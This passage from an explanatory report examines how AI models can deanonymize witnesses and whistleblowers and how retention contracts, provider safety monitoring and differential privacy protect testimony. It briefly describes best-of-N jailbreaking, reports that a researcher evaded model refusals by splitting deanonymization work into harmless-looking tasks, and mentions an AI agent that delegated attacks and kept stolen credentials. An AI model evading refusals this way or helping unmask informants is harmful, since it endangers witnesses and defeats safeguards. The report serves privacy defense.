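The stallholder is fairly safe from this kind of attack because she spoke instead of writing, and her words reached the report through a transcriber and a translator. The technician wrote her complaint herself. No public model can recognize her style, but her employer has years of her emails to compare with the complaint. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that measures features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, then gives the measurements to a model to assess whether two texts have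 the same author.

Staufer and colleagues built a tool for whistleblowers in the technician's position. It marks risky words, asks users how worried they are about each one, and removes or generalizes them. A language model then rewrites the text in a neutral style. They tested the style protection on film reviews by 62 people. Software attributed 98.81% of the reviews to the right author before rewriting and 31.22% afterwards. The rewritten text kept up to 73.1% of its original meaning by an automatic measure.

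That was a large improvement in 2024, but random guessing among 62 people would be right less than 2% of the time. The test also predates cheap agents that can combine analysis of writing style with web searches. The tool's most durable idea is to ask the whistleblower, since only she knows that three people heard a certain remark.

Newer rewriting methods target style more directly. *I Am No One* (2026) has a model describe an author's writing habits before paraphrasing, and reports that the paraphrased text resisted identification by an attacker who knew the method. Nobody has yet tested it on transcribed speech. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting with AI helps only partially. Rewriting also leaves the facts in the complaint unchanged.

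### Who could identify an informant this way

The provider of a hosted model is in the best technical position to identify an informant. It has the full testimony before any redaction, the investigator's account details, and models as good as any in these tests. There is no public evidence that a provider has tried to identify anyone's informants, and it would have little reason to. But an employee with access might try, or a government might demand that the company do it.

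Anyone who obtains a provider log can do the same without the provider's help. The 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from the copyright case are the kind of text these attacks exploit, and a thief who copied them would ignore the court's limits on who may read them. Someone who can only watch the encrypted connection might infer something from the traffic, but would not have the text to search with.

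Readers of a published report have much less to work with, but there are many more of them, and they don't need a warrant or a break-in. AI companies also can't stop them. None of the attacking models refused in the AURA tests, and Li got around refusals by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks. Open-weight models run without any provider to monitor them.

A published report also stays available while attacks improve. With no defense applied to the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. New public information adds to the risk, such as a scientist's paper that comes out a year after the interview describing it. If the stallholder's daughter later posts about growing up beside the onion stall, a search could connect her mother to a report that was safe when the group published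 it.

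## Zero-retention contracts and the 30-day rule of June 2026

An organization that wants to use a hosted model despite these dangers can try to limit them by contract. The terms it can get depend on the product, whether the provider approves the organization as a customer and, since June 2026, the model.

### What each term covers

A contract term that bars training on customer data keeps testimony out of the model's weights. OpenAI has applied one to its API since March 2023, and Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' data without their permission.

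A retention term sets how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, but it may apply to only one of several copies. OpenAI's API can make two. One goes into the 30-day abuse log. The other, called application state, supports certain features, such as resuming an earlier conversation. Developers can often turn off the second copy with a setting named "store". The first copy still goes into the abuse log, though a developer who changes the setting might reasonably conclude that OpenAI keeps nothing.

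ZDR keeps prompts and answers out of that log and forces the "store" setting off. OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring also keeps them out of the log but still allows application state to be stored, so a transcript can remain on OpenAI's servers for 30 days. Both arrangements require OpenAI's approval.

Anthropic now calls its older form of ZDR "Legacy ZDR", and Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines its coverage narrowly. Legacy ZDR covers the API but not the chat interfaces of Claude Team and Claude Enterprise, so a newsroom that buys Enterprise accounts for its reporters gets no ZDR for their chats. It also excludes Anthropic's web console, where a developer might paste in a real transcript to test a prompt. It applies to one organization account at a time, so if the human rights group opens a second account for a field office, that account starts without ZDR.

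Staff-access terms limit which of the provider's staff may read stored text, usually to a few reviewers and only after an automated system has flagged something. Notice terms require the provider to tell the customer about a legal demand, though a gag order overrides them.

Location terms specify the country where the provider stores text and, less often, where it processes that text. OpenAI offers ten storage regions but processes text locally in only three: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A London newsroom that chooses the UK region has its text stored in Britain, but OpenAI may process the text elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. Account and usage data may leave the region in any case. Under ZDR the provider stores little text, so where it processes the text matters more.

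### Thirty days for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days. Fable was for general use. Mythos, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule applied even to customers with zero-data-retention contracts and to those who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already stored their chats.

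Anthropic's reason was that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an ordinary failed attempt, and only someone who sees them together can recognize the attack. OpenAI accepts this part of the argument. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

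*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Some attackers also use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, so Anthropic can't exempt an account just because it trusts the owner.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the text unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

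For customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, it is less clear who holds the text. AWS's *Data retention*, written for the June launch, said that AWS would share customers' Fable 5 prompts and answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. Anthropic now states that the data stay inside AWS. The two statements may describe different dates, but a group using Bedrock should ask AWS to confirm in writing who holds the text now, because a court would approach that company.

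In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might hurt the business. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. These customers mostly accepted the safety argument, but they owed confidentiality to the people their data concerned, as does an organization that holds testimony. If the human rights group summarizes ten interviews a week, a 30-day log contains about 43 of them at any moment, and a single warrant or break-in could expose them all.

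### Moving the log to the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), at the start of September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable until EFS was ready. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS is in public beta.

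The two systems work similarly. After the model answers, the prompt and answer go into cloud storage that the customer controls and can encrypt with its own key. The provider's monitoring software searches recent traffic for patterns. If Anthropic's monitor finds one, it sends the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity. Both companies promise that none of their staff will read the text.

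Monitoring still requires access to the readable text of the stallholder's testimony. Under the older zero-data-retention (ZDR) terms, the provider's software processed the testimony once, for the few seconds it took to answer. Now the software may decrypt it again days later to compare it with other requests.

These designs weaken part of the case for the June rule. Someone has to keep the text for a while to detect an attack that unfolds over weeks, but it doesn't have to be Anthropic. But Anthropic concedes that a person reviewing flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under EFS that person works for the customer, which is little help if the customer is misusing the model.

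The important change for informants is that the new systems create a log and give it to the organization, whereas legacy ZDR left none after the answer. This helps the ministry source in one respect, because a court that wants the log will probably go to the newspaper, which will then know about the demand and can raise reporter's privilege. But the newspaper also has to protect the log, and a legal hold could stop it from deleting anything. The stallholder is worse off than under legacy ZDR if soldiers seize a laptop signed in to the investigator's cloud account.

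The factory technician may be even worse off. Anthropic let customers review flags themselves because many wanted their own staff to do it. If her employer runs its whistleblower channel on the same account as its other AI tools, the security team that investigates a flagged complaint may work for the managers she accused. To prevent this, the company would need a separate account and separate reviewers for the channel.

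Small organizations may not get these terms. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that filling in the application form doesn't guarantee access. Accepted customers must pay for the cloud storage and need somebody who can manage keys and access rules. A group that wants customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review must turn on each one separately.

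### What applies to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as subject to the 30-day rule, with a designation date of 9 November 2026. The table compares its terms with the alternatives but omits the exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR).

| Service | Does the provider train on the text? | Where prompts and answers remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | It may, unless the user opts out | With OpenAI until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
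| OpenAI API, default terms | Only if the customer opts in | In OpenAI's log for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | Only if the customer opts in | Nowhere |
| OpenAI API with ZDR and Private Safety Processing | Only if the customer opts in | In the customer's own storage |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard terms | Only with the customer's permission | With Anthropic or the cloud company for at least 30 days |
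| Claude Fable 5.2 with EFS storage | No | In the customer's own storage |
| Claude models outside the 30-day rule, with Legacy ZDR | Only with the customer's permission | Nowhere |

Anthropic also lets customers it considers eligible use Fable 5.2 with ZDR and without EFS, but only for their own internal business applications and for a limited time. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement, so a group whose safety plan depends on it should decide now what to do if it ends.

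The simplest way around the 30-day rule is to use a model that isn't on Anthropic's list of covered models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The difference in quality may not matter much for translating or summarizing an interview. A customer with Legacy ZDR can also allow 30-day retention in a single workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. If somebody requests Fable 5 from a workspace with ZDR, the API returns an error and stores nothing. But there is no warning if somebody pastes testimony into the workspace with retention.

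Without a ZDR agreement, it is less certain whether Anthropic retains data from the other Claude models. Anthropic states that it doesn't retain prompts and answers by default except for Covered Models, but its console labels 30-day retention as the standard setting. An organization with nothing in writing should assume its data is kept for 30 days.

OpenAI sets retention by the type of request and the customer's approved controls, and has no general 30-day rule for its strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra should therefore fall under the ordinary API terms, under which OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default and keeps none for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A customer should get this confirmed in writing, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a model for particular customers after notifying them.

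OpenAI can then apply either "Private Retention" or "Safety Retention". Under Private Retention, it keeps encrypted logs on its own systems, and staff may read them only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI's August promise that its personnel would not see flagged content therefore doesn't protect every customer that once had ZDR.

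None of these commercial terms help a freelancer with a consumer subscription. She cannot buy ZDR for the app she uses, so OpenAI's decision to keep offering it did not affect her.

### What remains under ZDR

Zero data retention (ZDR) covers only the prompt and the answer. Anything the customer chooses to store remains, and the provider keeps some data for safety or legal reasons.

| What may remain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
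|---|---|---|
| Data the law requires the company to keep | As long as the law requires | As long as the law requires |
| Flagged text | If OpenAI has moved the customer to Safety Retention | Up to two years |
| Uploaded files | Until deletion or a set expiry date | Until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Large jobs sent as a batch | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Files created while the model runs code | Until the session's container expires | Up to 30 days |
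| Cached prompts, kept to speed up repeated requests | Encrypted numerical form, up to 24 hours | Numerical form in memory until the cache expires |
| Text sent to outside tools | Under the other company's terms | Under the other company's terms |

Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. These classifiers label text by the kind of harm it might involve. A label doesn't reveal what the stallholder said, but a series of timestamped labels for violent content could show when a group was working on accounts of killings.

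Uploading files, the third row in the table, is probably the most common way to lose ZDR without noticing. Suppose the group's developer uploads all 300 transcripts so that investigators can search them. The group's ZDR agreement covers every question the investigators ask, but the whole archive stays on the provider's servers until somebody deletes it. Anthropic generally doesn't block such requests under ZDR. For customers who handle medical records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the API returns an error if a request uses a feature outside the agreement.

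Outside tools are almost as easy to overlook. A web search, for example, can send details of testimony to another company. Recent versions of Anthropic's own search tool fall outside ZDR by default because they run code to filter results, although a developer can turn the filtering off.

Organizations can prevent some of these mistakes with software rather than relying on staff to remember the contract. On Amazon Bedrock, an administrator can set retention to "none" and stop anyone in the organization from changing it. Models that require retention then become unavailable. This is stronger than a staff policy, but it covers only what passes through Bedrock, so a reporter can still paste the same notes into a private ChatGPT account.

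### Whether testimony could trigger a safety flag

For people who collect accounts of atrocities, the most important exception is flagged text, because Anthropic can keep it for two years even under a zero-retention contract. No one has published measurements of how often safety systems flag witness testimony, so what follows is inferred from the companies' rules.

The monitoring introduced in 2026 is mostly meant to detect threats unrelated to testimony. Anthropic names attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A request to summarize an account of two men shot at a checkpoint resembles neither, and a good classifier should be able to tell a description of violence from a plan to commit it.

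Other testimony can look more like misuse. An investigator documenting a poison attack might ask over several weeks which substances cause the symptoms survivors described, how long those symptoms last and how someone could have spread the substances. Together, these questions resemble research for such an attack, and a monitor that compares requests over time is more likely to flag them than one that checks each request alone. The ministry source might give the reporter internal emails containing working passwords, which could look like stolen credentials.

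Even a very accurate classifier makes mistakes if it checks enough text. At an invented error rate of one false flag per 1,000 prompts, the group should expect six false flags if it sends 20 prompts for each of its 300 transcripts. At one per 10,000, also an invented rate, it would still have about a 45% chance of at least one. The mistakes would probably fall more often on the most violent accounts, because those are the most likely to look dangerous, and the witnesses who gave them often have the most to fear.

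After a false flag, the provider may keep the witness's words for up to two years and an approved reviewer may read them, though this doesn't mean that her name reaches her enemies. The longer storage is probably the greater danger, since a court or a thief would have up to 24 times as long to obtain her words as with a 30-day log. EFS ought to help because no Anthropic employee can review the content. But Anthropic's general rule lets it keep flagged text whatever retention arrangement a customer has, so a group joining EFS should ask whether that rule still applies to it.

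The only firm rule concerns images of children. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any possible match for staff to examine, even under ZDR. The same exception applies to OpenAI's private monitoring systems. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. If an investigator uploads a photograph of an abused child's injuries as evidence, OpenAI staff could therefore view it, and the police could receive a report about the investigator's account.

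A written account of the same abuse contains no image, so this scan should not apply to it, but the reporting law is not limited to images. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, it has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, which a survivor may describe in words. The law does not require companies to search for such descriptions, but a reviewer who opens a flagged interview might decide that the company has to report it. No public case shows that this has happened with testimony. A group that interviews child survivors should still ask the provider whether it would report such an account before uploading anything, and should keep photographs off hosted models altogether.

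### What a contract cannot do

ZDR kept some customers' prompts out of the preservation order in the *New York Times* case, but a ZDR agreement would not prevent a judge from ordering a provider to start recording a particular customer's traffic. Both companies' terms make exceptions where the law requires them.

A promise of good security doesn't stop a breach either. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz had found it within minutes, so other people may have found it first. The open database could not have exposed the chats if DeepSeek had never logged them, so not storing the text protects an informant better than any promise to guard it carefully.

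Many leaks happen without any mistake by the provider. Of the four transcription services that Freedom of the Press Foundation examined, only Otter.ai and Rev offer every user two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. On the others, someone who finds a reporter's reused password in an unrelated breach may be able to download her interviews. The foundation advises deleting transcripts from the service after downloading them, and avoiding transcription services for audio that could put people at risk.

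A promise from one company in the chain also doesn't bind the others. Otter.ai tells customers that OpenAI and Anthropic do not store the data they process for it, but Otter stores the recordings and holds the encryption keys. A reporter who reads only the part about OpenAI and Anthropic could easily miss this.

The person who spoke usually has no contract with any of these companies. In August 2025, Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, filed a proposed class action against Otter in federal court. He alleged that its notetaker had recorded a video call he was on and that Otter used such recordings to train its models without the consent of everyone on the call. According to the complaint, Otter left its account holders to get permission from the other participants.

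The stallholder depends on the investigator in the same way. If a provider broke its promise about her testimony, the human rights group could claim damages or cancel its account, but neither would make her words secret again. She might have a claim of her own under privacy law, but she could hardly pursue it without the risk of the soldiers learning she had talked.

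## Differential privacy tested on training data and interview transcripts

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a result computed from many records, such as a count or a trained model, can reveal about any one of them, whatever an attacker does with the result. This guarantee doesn't depend on a company keeping its promise, as a zero-retention contract does, or cover only the attacks that somebody tried, as a leakage test does. How well DP protects a witness depends on the size of the privacy parameter ε, on what counts as one record, and on whether the task involves many records at all.

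### What the guarantee means

Suppose the human rights group runs a computation M on its 300 transcripts, and M includes deliberate randomness. Let D be the file with the stallholder's transcript and D′ the same file without it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two files that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The rule also holds with D and D′ swapped, so including her transcript can make a result at most e^ε times more or less likely, apart from δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the result would be equally likely either way and would reveal nothing about whether she talked. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, so it should be tiny. (The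 ε in the TRAP penalty is an unrelated threshold.)

With δ = 0, the rule lets a result raise an adversary's odds that her transcript is in the file by a factor of at most e^ε. If the state starts with a 1% suspicion, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1 they can rise to 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, and the probability can reach about 97%. The last column of the table starts from a 25% suspicion, which the state might hold if it knows that one of four stallholders talked.

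| ε | Largest factor | Suspicion of 1% can rise to | Suspicion of 25% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 48% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 71% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But they hold even against a state that has read the other 299 transcripts.

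Differential privacy hides whether an informant contributed testimony, but it does not hide what the file shows about people like her. If the group collecting testimony reports that everyone trading at the northern checkpoint one morning saw the soldiers, the state has a reason to question any of those traders, even one who never gave an interview.

### One record or one person

Most DP guarantees cover one record, but a witness may have several. Suppose the stallholder gave five interviews and the group trains a model with ε = 2 for each record. Removing each interview can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e², so removing all five can change it by up to e¹⁰. Her effective ε is therefore 10, and the 1% suspicion can rise to 99.6% instead of 6.9%. The failure probability, δ, grows even faster and can go from one in 100,000 to about 3%.

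Person-level DP treats everything from one person as a single unit, so D′ leaves out all five interviews. This requires more noise, and somebody has to know which records belong to whom. Szep and colleagues could not test person-level DP because their hospital data did not group documents by patient. A group that wants this protection needs a code for each informant and has to guard the list of codes as carefully as the transcripts.

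Records grouped by person often still concern other people. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes person-level training on about 80,000 Enron emails from 148 people, an average of about 540 each. The researchers used only sent mail, because received, forwarded and duplicated messages mix several people's words. Testimony has the same problem, because grouping the file by interviewee does not protect a stallholder named in her neighbor's interview.

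### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. The program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would make the model predict that record better.
3. It clips each gradient. If the changes are larger overall than a fixed limit, it shrinks them to the limit, so no record can pull the model further than any other.
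4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the weights with the result.
5. It works out how much of the privacy budget the steps so far have used, and training has to end before the total passes the chosen ε.

Clipping limits how much the stallholder's transcript can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all. The program adds the same amount of noise whether the batch holds thirty records or half a million, so the noise in the average shrinks as the batch grows. Google trained its differentially private model VaultGemma on batches of about 518,000 text sequences. If the group put all 300 transcripts into every batch with the same noise setting, the noise in the average would be about 1,700 times as large as Google's. The group would also need a higher noise setting to reach the same ε, because each transcript would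 be used in every step.

### What private fine-tuning prevented and what it cost

The clearest evidence that differential privacy stops extraction comes from Noor and colleagues, who repeated their test for extracting planted email addresses and phone numbers, this time on models trained with differential privacy. At ε = 5, their attack recovered none of these details in 9,600 attempts across four models, even when a detail appeared 50 times in the training data. Ten random tries per detail also failed, and so did attacks on models trained at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

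The formal guarantee doesn't explain that result because it covered only single training examples. A phone number that appeared 50 times had an effective ε of up to 250, which is too high to rule anything out. The noise evidently protected the phone numbers far better than the guarantee required, but only against the attacks the researchers ran.

Clipping without noise did not reliably prevent extraction. In Llama-3.2-1B, it delayed extraction, but the attack still recovered every detail that appeared 50 times. In Gemma-3-1B, it raised the share of such details recovered from 61.7% to 83.3%.

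The noise made the models less accurate. The table shows how well they sorted news into four topics and judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score 25% on the first task and about 33% on the second.

| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
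| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These models had 75,000 ordinary training examples. A group with 300 transcripts should expect worse.

In the hospital study, Szep and colleagues fine-tuned with ε between 2 and 8. On the discharge summaries, DP reduced the output of any name in the dataset by over 60%. Across repeated runs, the average fell from 1,562 names to 327, while the score for writing follow-up plans fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. When the attack supplied the first letter of the right name, the model completed the name 27.3 times on average with DP, compared with 45.6 without it. Before fine-tuning, the model did so 25 times, so DP removed nearly all of the increase caused by fine-tuning, although Szep and colleagues describe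 the result as only a 40% reduction.

They also found training with DP unstable. It often needed larger batches and more time, results varied between runs, and some models began to repeat themselves. A stricter privacy budget did not reliably reduce the leak. In single runs, the model with ε = 2 produced 1,143 names from the dataset, while the model with the looser budget of ε = 6 produced 161. On the smallest of the three datasets, 2,553 pathology reports, the model's score for filling in tumor records dropped from 0.86 to 0.55. That dataset is still more than eight times the size of the group's archive.

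Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could stop memorization with DP only by losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. They attribute this loss to the clipping rule. A record can have a large gradient because it contains an unpredictable phone number, or because it shows a real pattern that the model hasn't learned yet. DP-SGD clips both to the same limit. If twenty of the 300 interviews describe a new kind of abuse, private training may suppress that pattern along with the witnesses' names.

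The studies disagree about how much differential privacy reduces usefulness, partly because their tasks differ. A follow-up plan for a German orthopedic patient is fairly standard, so a model can learn to write one from features common to thousands of records. Testimony varies much more, and the rare details are often the reason for collecting it.

Models trained with the same ε can leak different amounts. Marek and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on privately fine-tuned models and scored them by how often the attack ranked a training record above an outside one, where random guessing would score 0.5. At ε = 8, the strongest attack scored 0.64 against models fine-tuned with LoRA on text unlike the model's original training data, and 0.71 on similar text. On Enron emails, fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA raised the score from 0.73 to 0.91 at the same ε. Without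 DP, the attack was almost always right.

Testimony in a language with little text online may resemble the safer case, but nobody has tested this. The attack still averaged above 0.6 at ε = 0.1. Such a strict privacy budget should have kept it close to chance, so some of the score may reflect differences between the two sets of text rather than leakage.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters (weights), on 12 September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) call it the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never continued with the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some passages.

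The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This is strong protection for a page or two of text, but not for a person. The stallholder's forty-minute interview might be 6,000 words, or about 8,000 tokens, which would fill at least eight sequences. At eight sequences, her effective ε would be 16. Google's training mix also repeated some documents up to seven times, and each copy counted separately.

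VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, released in 2019. A model this weak would be a poor choice for summarizing testimony.

VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only the text that Google trained it on. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, they extracted 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning, in turn, doesn't erase anything the base model had already memorized. For a group worried about its own archive, private fine-tuning matters more than private pretraining.

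The 2026 studies still use VaultGemma as their example of a privately trained model, and no larger successor appears in them. Part of Google's recent work has been on tools. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models with JAX Privacy, the open-source library Google used for VaultGemma. An organization with tens of thousands of records and an engineer could try this workflow.

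### Why DP cannot hide one testimony in a prompt

Differentially private training does not protect the stallholder when the investigator pastes her transcript into a hosted model for a summary, because her transcript isn't in the training data. The provider's server receives her words as readable text before the model processes them, so even a perfectly private output would not keep them from the provider.

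Differential privacy works by hiding one person among many, so it can also hardly produce a useful summary of a single transcript. At a small ε, any other witness's transcript would have to be almost as likely to produce the same summary, so the summary couldn't mention the checkpoint, the soldiers or the two men.

### Rewriting a transcript before sending it

Some researchers apply DP to the text itself. The group would scramble the transcript on its own computer and send only the scrambled version, so the provider would never receive the original. DP-MLM, a method that Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, introduced, does this one token at a time. It blanks out a word and has a small language model score every word in its vocabulary as a replacement, using the original sentence as context. It clips the scores to a fixed range of width Δ, then draws a word at random with

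probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T = 2Δ / ε.

A large ε makes T small, so the draw favors words that fit. In one of the paper's examples, a cat that sat on a mat becomes a kitten that slept on a pillow. A small ε makes the draw nearly random. At ε = 10, the best-fitting word is at most e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the worst. Because the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, the software hardly ever picks the best one.

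In the AURA study, Li and colleagues applied DP-MLM to the 53 Anthropic interviews whose speakers AI could identify. The table shows how many speakers each attacking model still identified afterward.

| ε per token | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 70 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| 120 | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

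At ε = 10, no speakers were identifiable, but the rewrites kept none of the analytic content, and a sample passage begins "compassion anderson hz vascular extant". At ε = 140, the rewrites kept 59.3% of the content, but the attackers still identified between 4 and 10 speakers. AURA kept more content and left fewer speakers identifiable.

The readable rewrites may be more dangerous to a human rights group than the gibberish. In the same sample, the speaker appears to be a researcher who studies health care for older people, but DP-MLM at ε = 140 turned this into "a clinical care professional" in a sentence that reads quite naturally. A similar error in testimony could turn a soldier into a policeman, and the provider's summary would repeat it with no sign that anything had changed.

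The budgets in the table apply to each token, and they add up. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) explains that rewriting ten words at ε each uses 10ε in total, and that the same addition applies to a person's sentences and documents. If each of the stallholder's 6,000 words counts as one token, ε = 10 per token adds up to 60,000 for the interview. Even a single word at ε = 10 could raise a 1% suspicion to 99.6%. Keeping the whole interview at ε = 10 would leave only 1/600 for each word, so the software would be choosing words almost at random.

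By default, DP-MLM also leaves common words such as "the" and "on" unchanged. That lowers the sum, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover those words.

So the zeros in the first row come from the attackers having hardly any meaning left to work with, not from the guarantee, which permits almost anything at 60,000. Methods that rewrite a whole document at once avoid the word-by-word sum but face the same difficulty. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) notes that they need budgets of around 1,000 to produce meaningful text.

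### Counts and trends

Differential privacy works much better when the group publishes information about many witnesses. Ordinary totals can expose people. If the group's website says that 40 witnesses have described shootings at checkpoints, and the number becomes 41 the day after soldiers saw an investigator at the market, the state learns what the new witness talked about.

To prevent this, the group can add random noise to the total before publishing it. If each witness counts at most once, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε gives ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1, the published number is within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. A reader who sees 42 instead of 40 still learns how widespread the shootings are, but can't tell whether any particular person talked.

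The same noise would make a count of two witnesses in a small village useless, so the group should publish counts for larger areas or longer periods. It also has to plan its releases to limit how many figures include the same witness. If it updates a running total every month at ε = 1, a witness counted for a year has an effective ε of 12. If it publishes a count of only the new interviews each month, a witness who gives one interview appears in one figure, and her ε remains 1.

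To help produce the figures, an AI model on the group's own machine could label each transcript by type of abuse, and the group could then publish noisy totals of the labels. The privacy guarantee covers the totals even if the model mislabels transcripts, provided each label depends only on its own transcript. In December 2025, Google Research announced a differentially private framework for studying how people use AI chatbots, which similarly involves finding trends in many private conversations.

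### Synthetic testimony

The group may also want realistic text to share, perhaps with a developer building a search tool. It could fine-tune a model on its transcripts with differential privacy, then use the model to generate fictional interviews. Generating more text after training uses no more of the privacy budget, so the developer could receive thousands of these interviews under the same guarantee.

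The invented interviews may get other facts wrong as well as names. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its earlier training data, then had it write articles on some of the same topics. On AI topics, the original articles supported 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so the model had apparently learned none of the new facts at ε = 8.

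These differences are small, and the automatic scoring was imperfect. Human raters found a larger gap in the better articles, where the source supported 54% of the claims after ordinary training and 32% after private training at ε = 16. The problem did not show up in a common measure of how well a model predicts text, on which the private models often scored better.

Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to the noise, which spreads the model's predictions over more possible words, including false ones. A fact had to appear several times in the training data before a private model learned it, and under stricter privacy budgets the model failed to learn even the most frequent facts they tested. This is partly what DP is meant to do, since it should suppress something only one witness said. But the model made something up where the fact belonged instead of leaving a gap.

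The private models also tended to repeat the same false claims. Investigators look for details that several witnesses mention independently, and twenty synthetic interviews could all contain the same account of a massacre that never happened. The group can use synthetic interviews to test software or train new staff, but it should label every page as synthetic and never use the text as evidence or to estimate how common an abuse is.

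### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

Defenders of DP can fairly answer these disappointing results by pointing out that its limit applies to any attack on the released model or text, including future attacks by someone with far more computing power and every other transcript. Every other method in these studies relies on tests against known attacks. TRAP has not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it, and AURA has been tested against only three attacking models.

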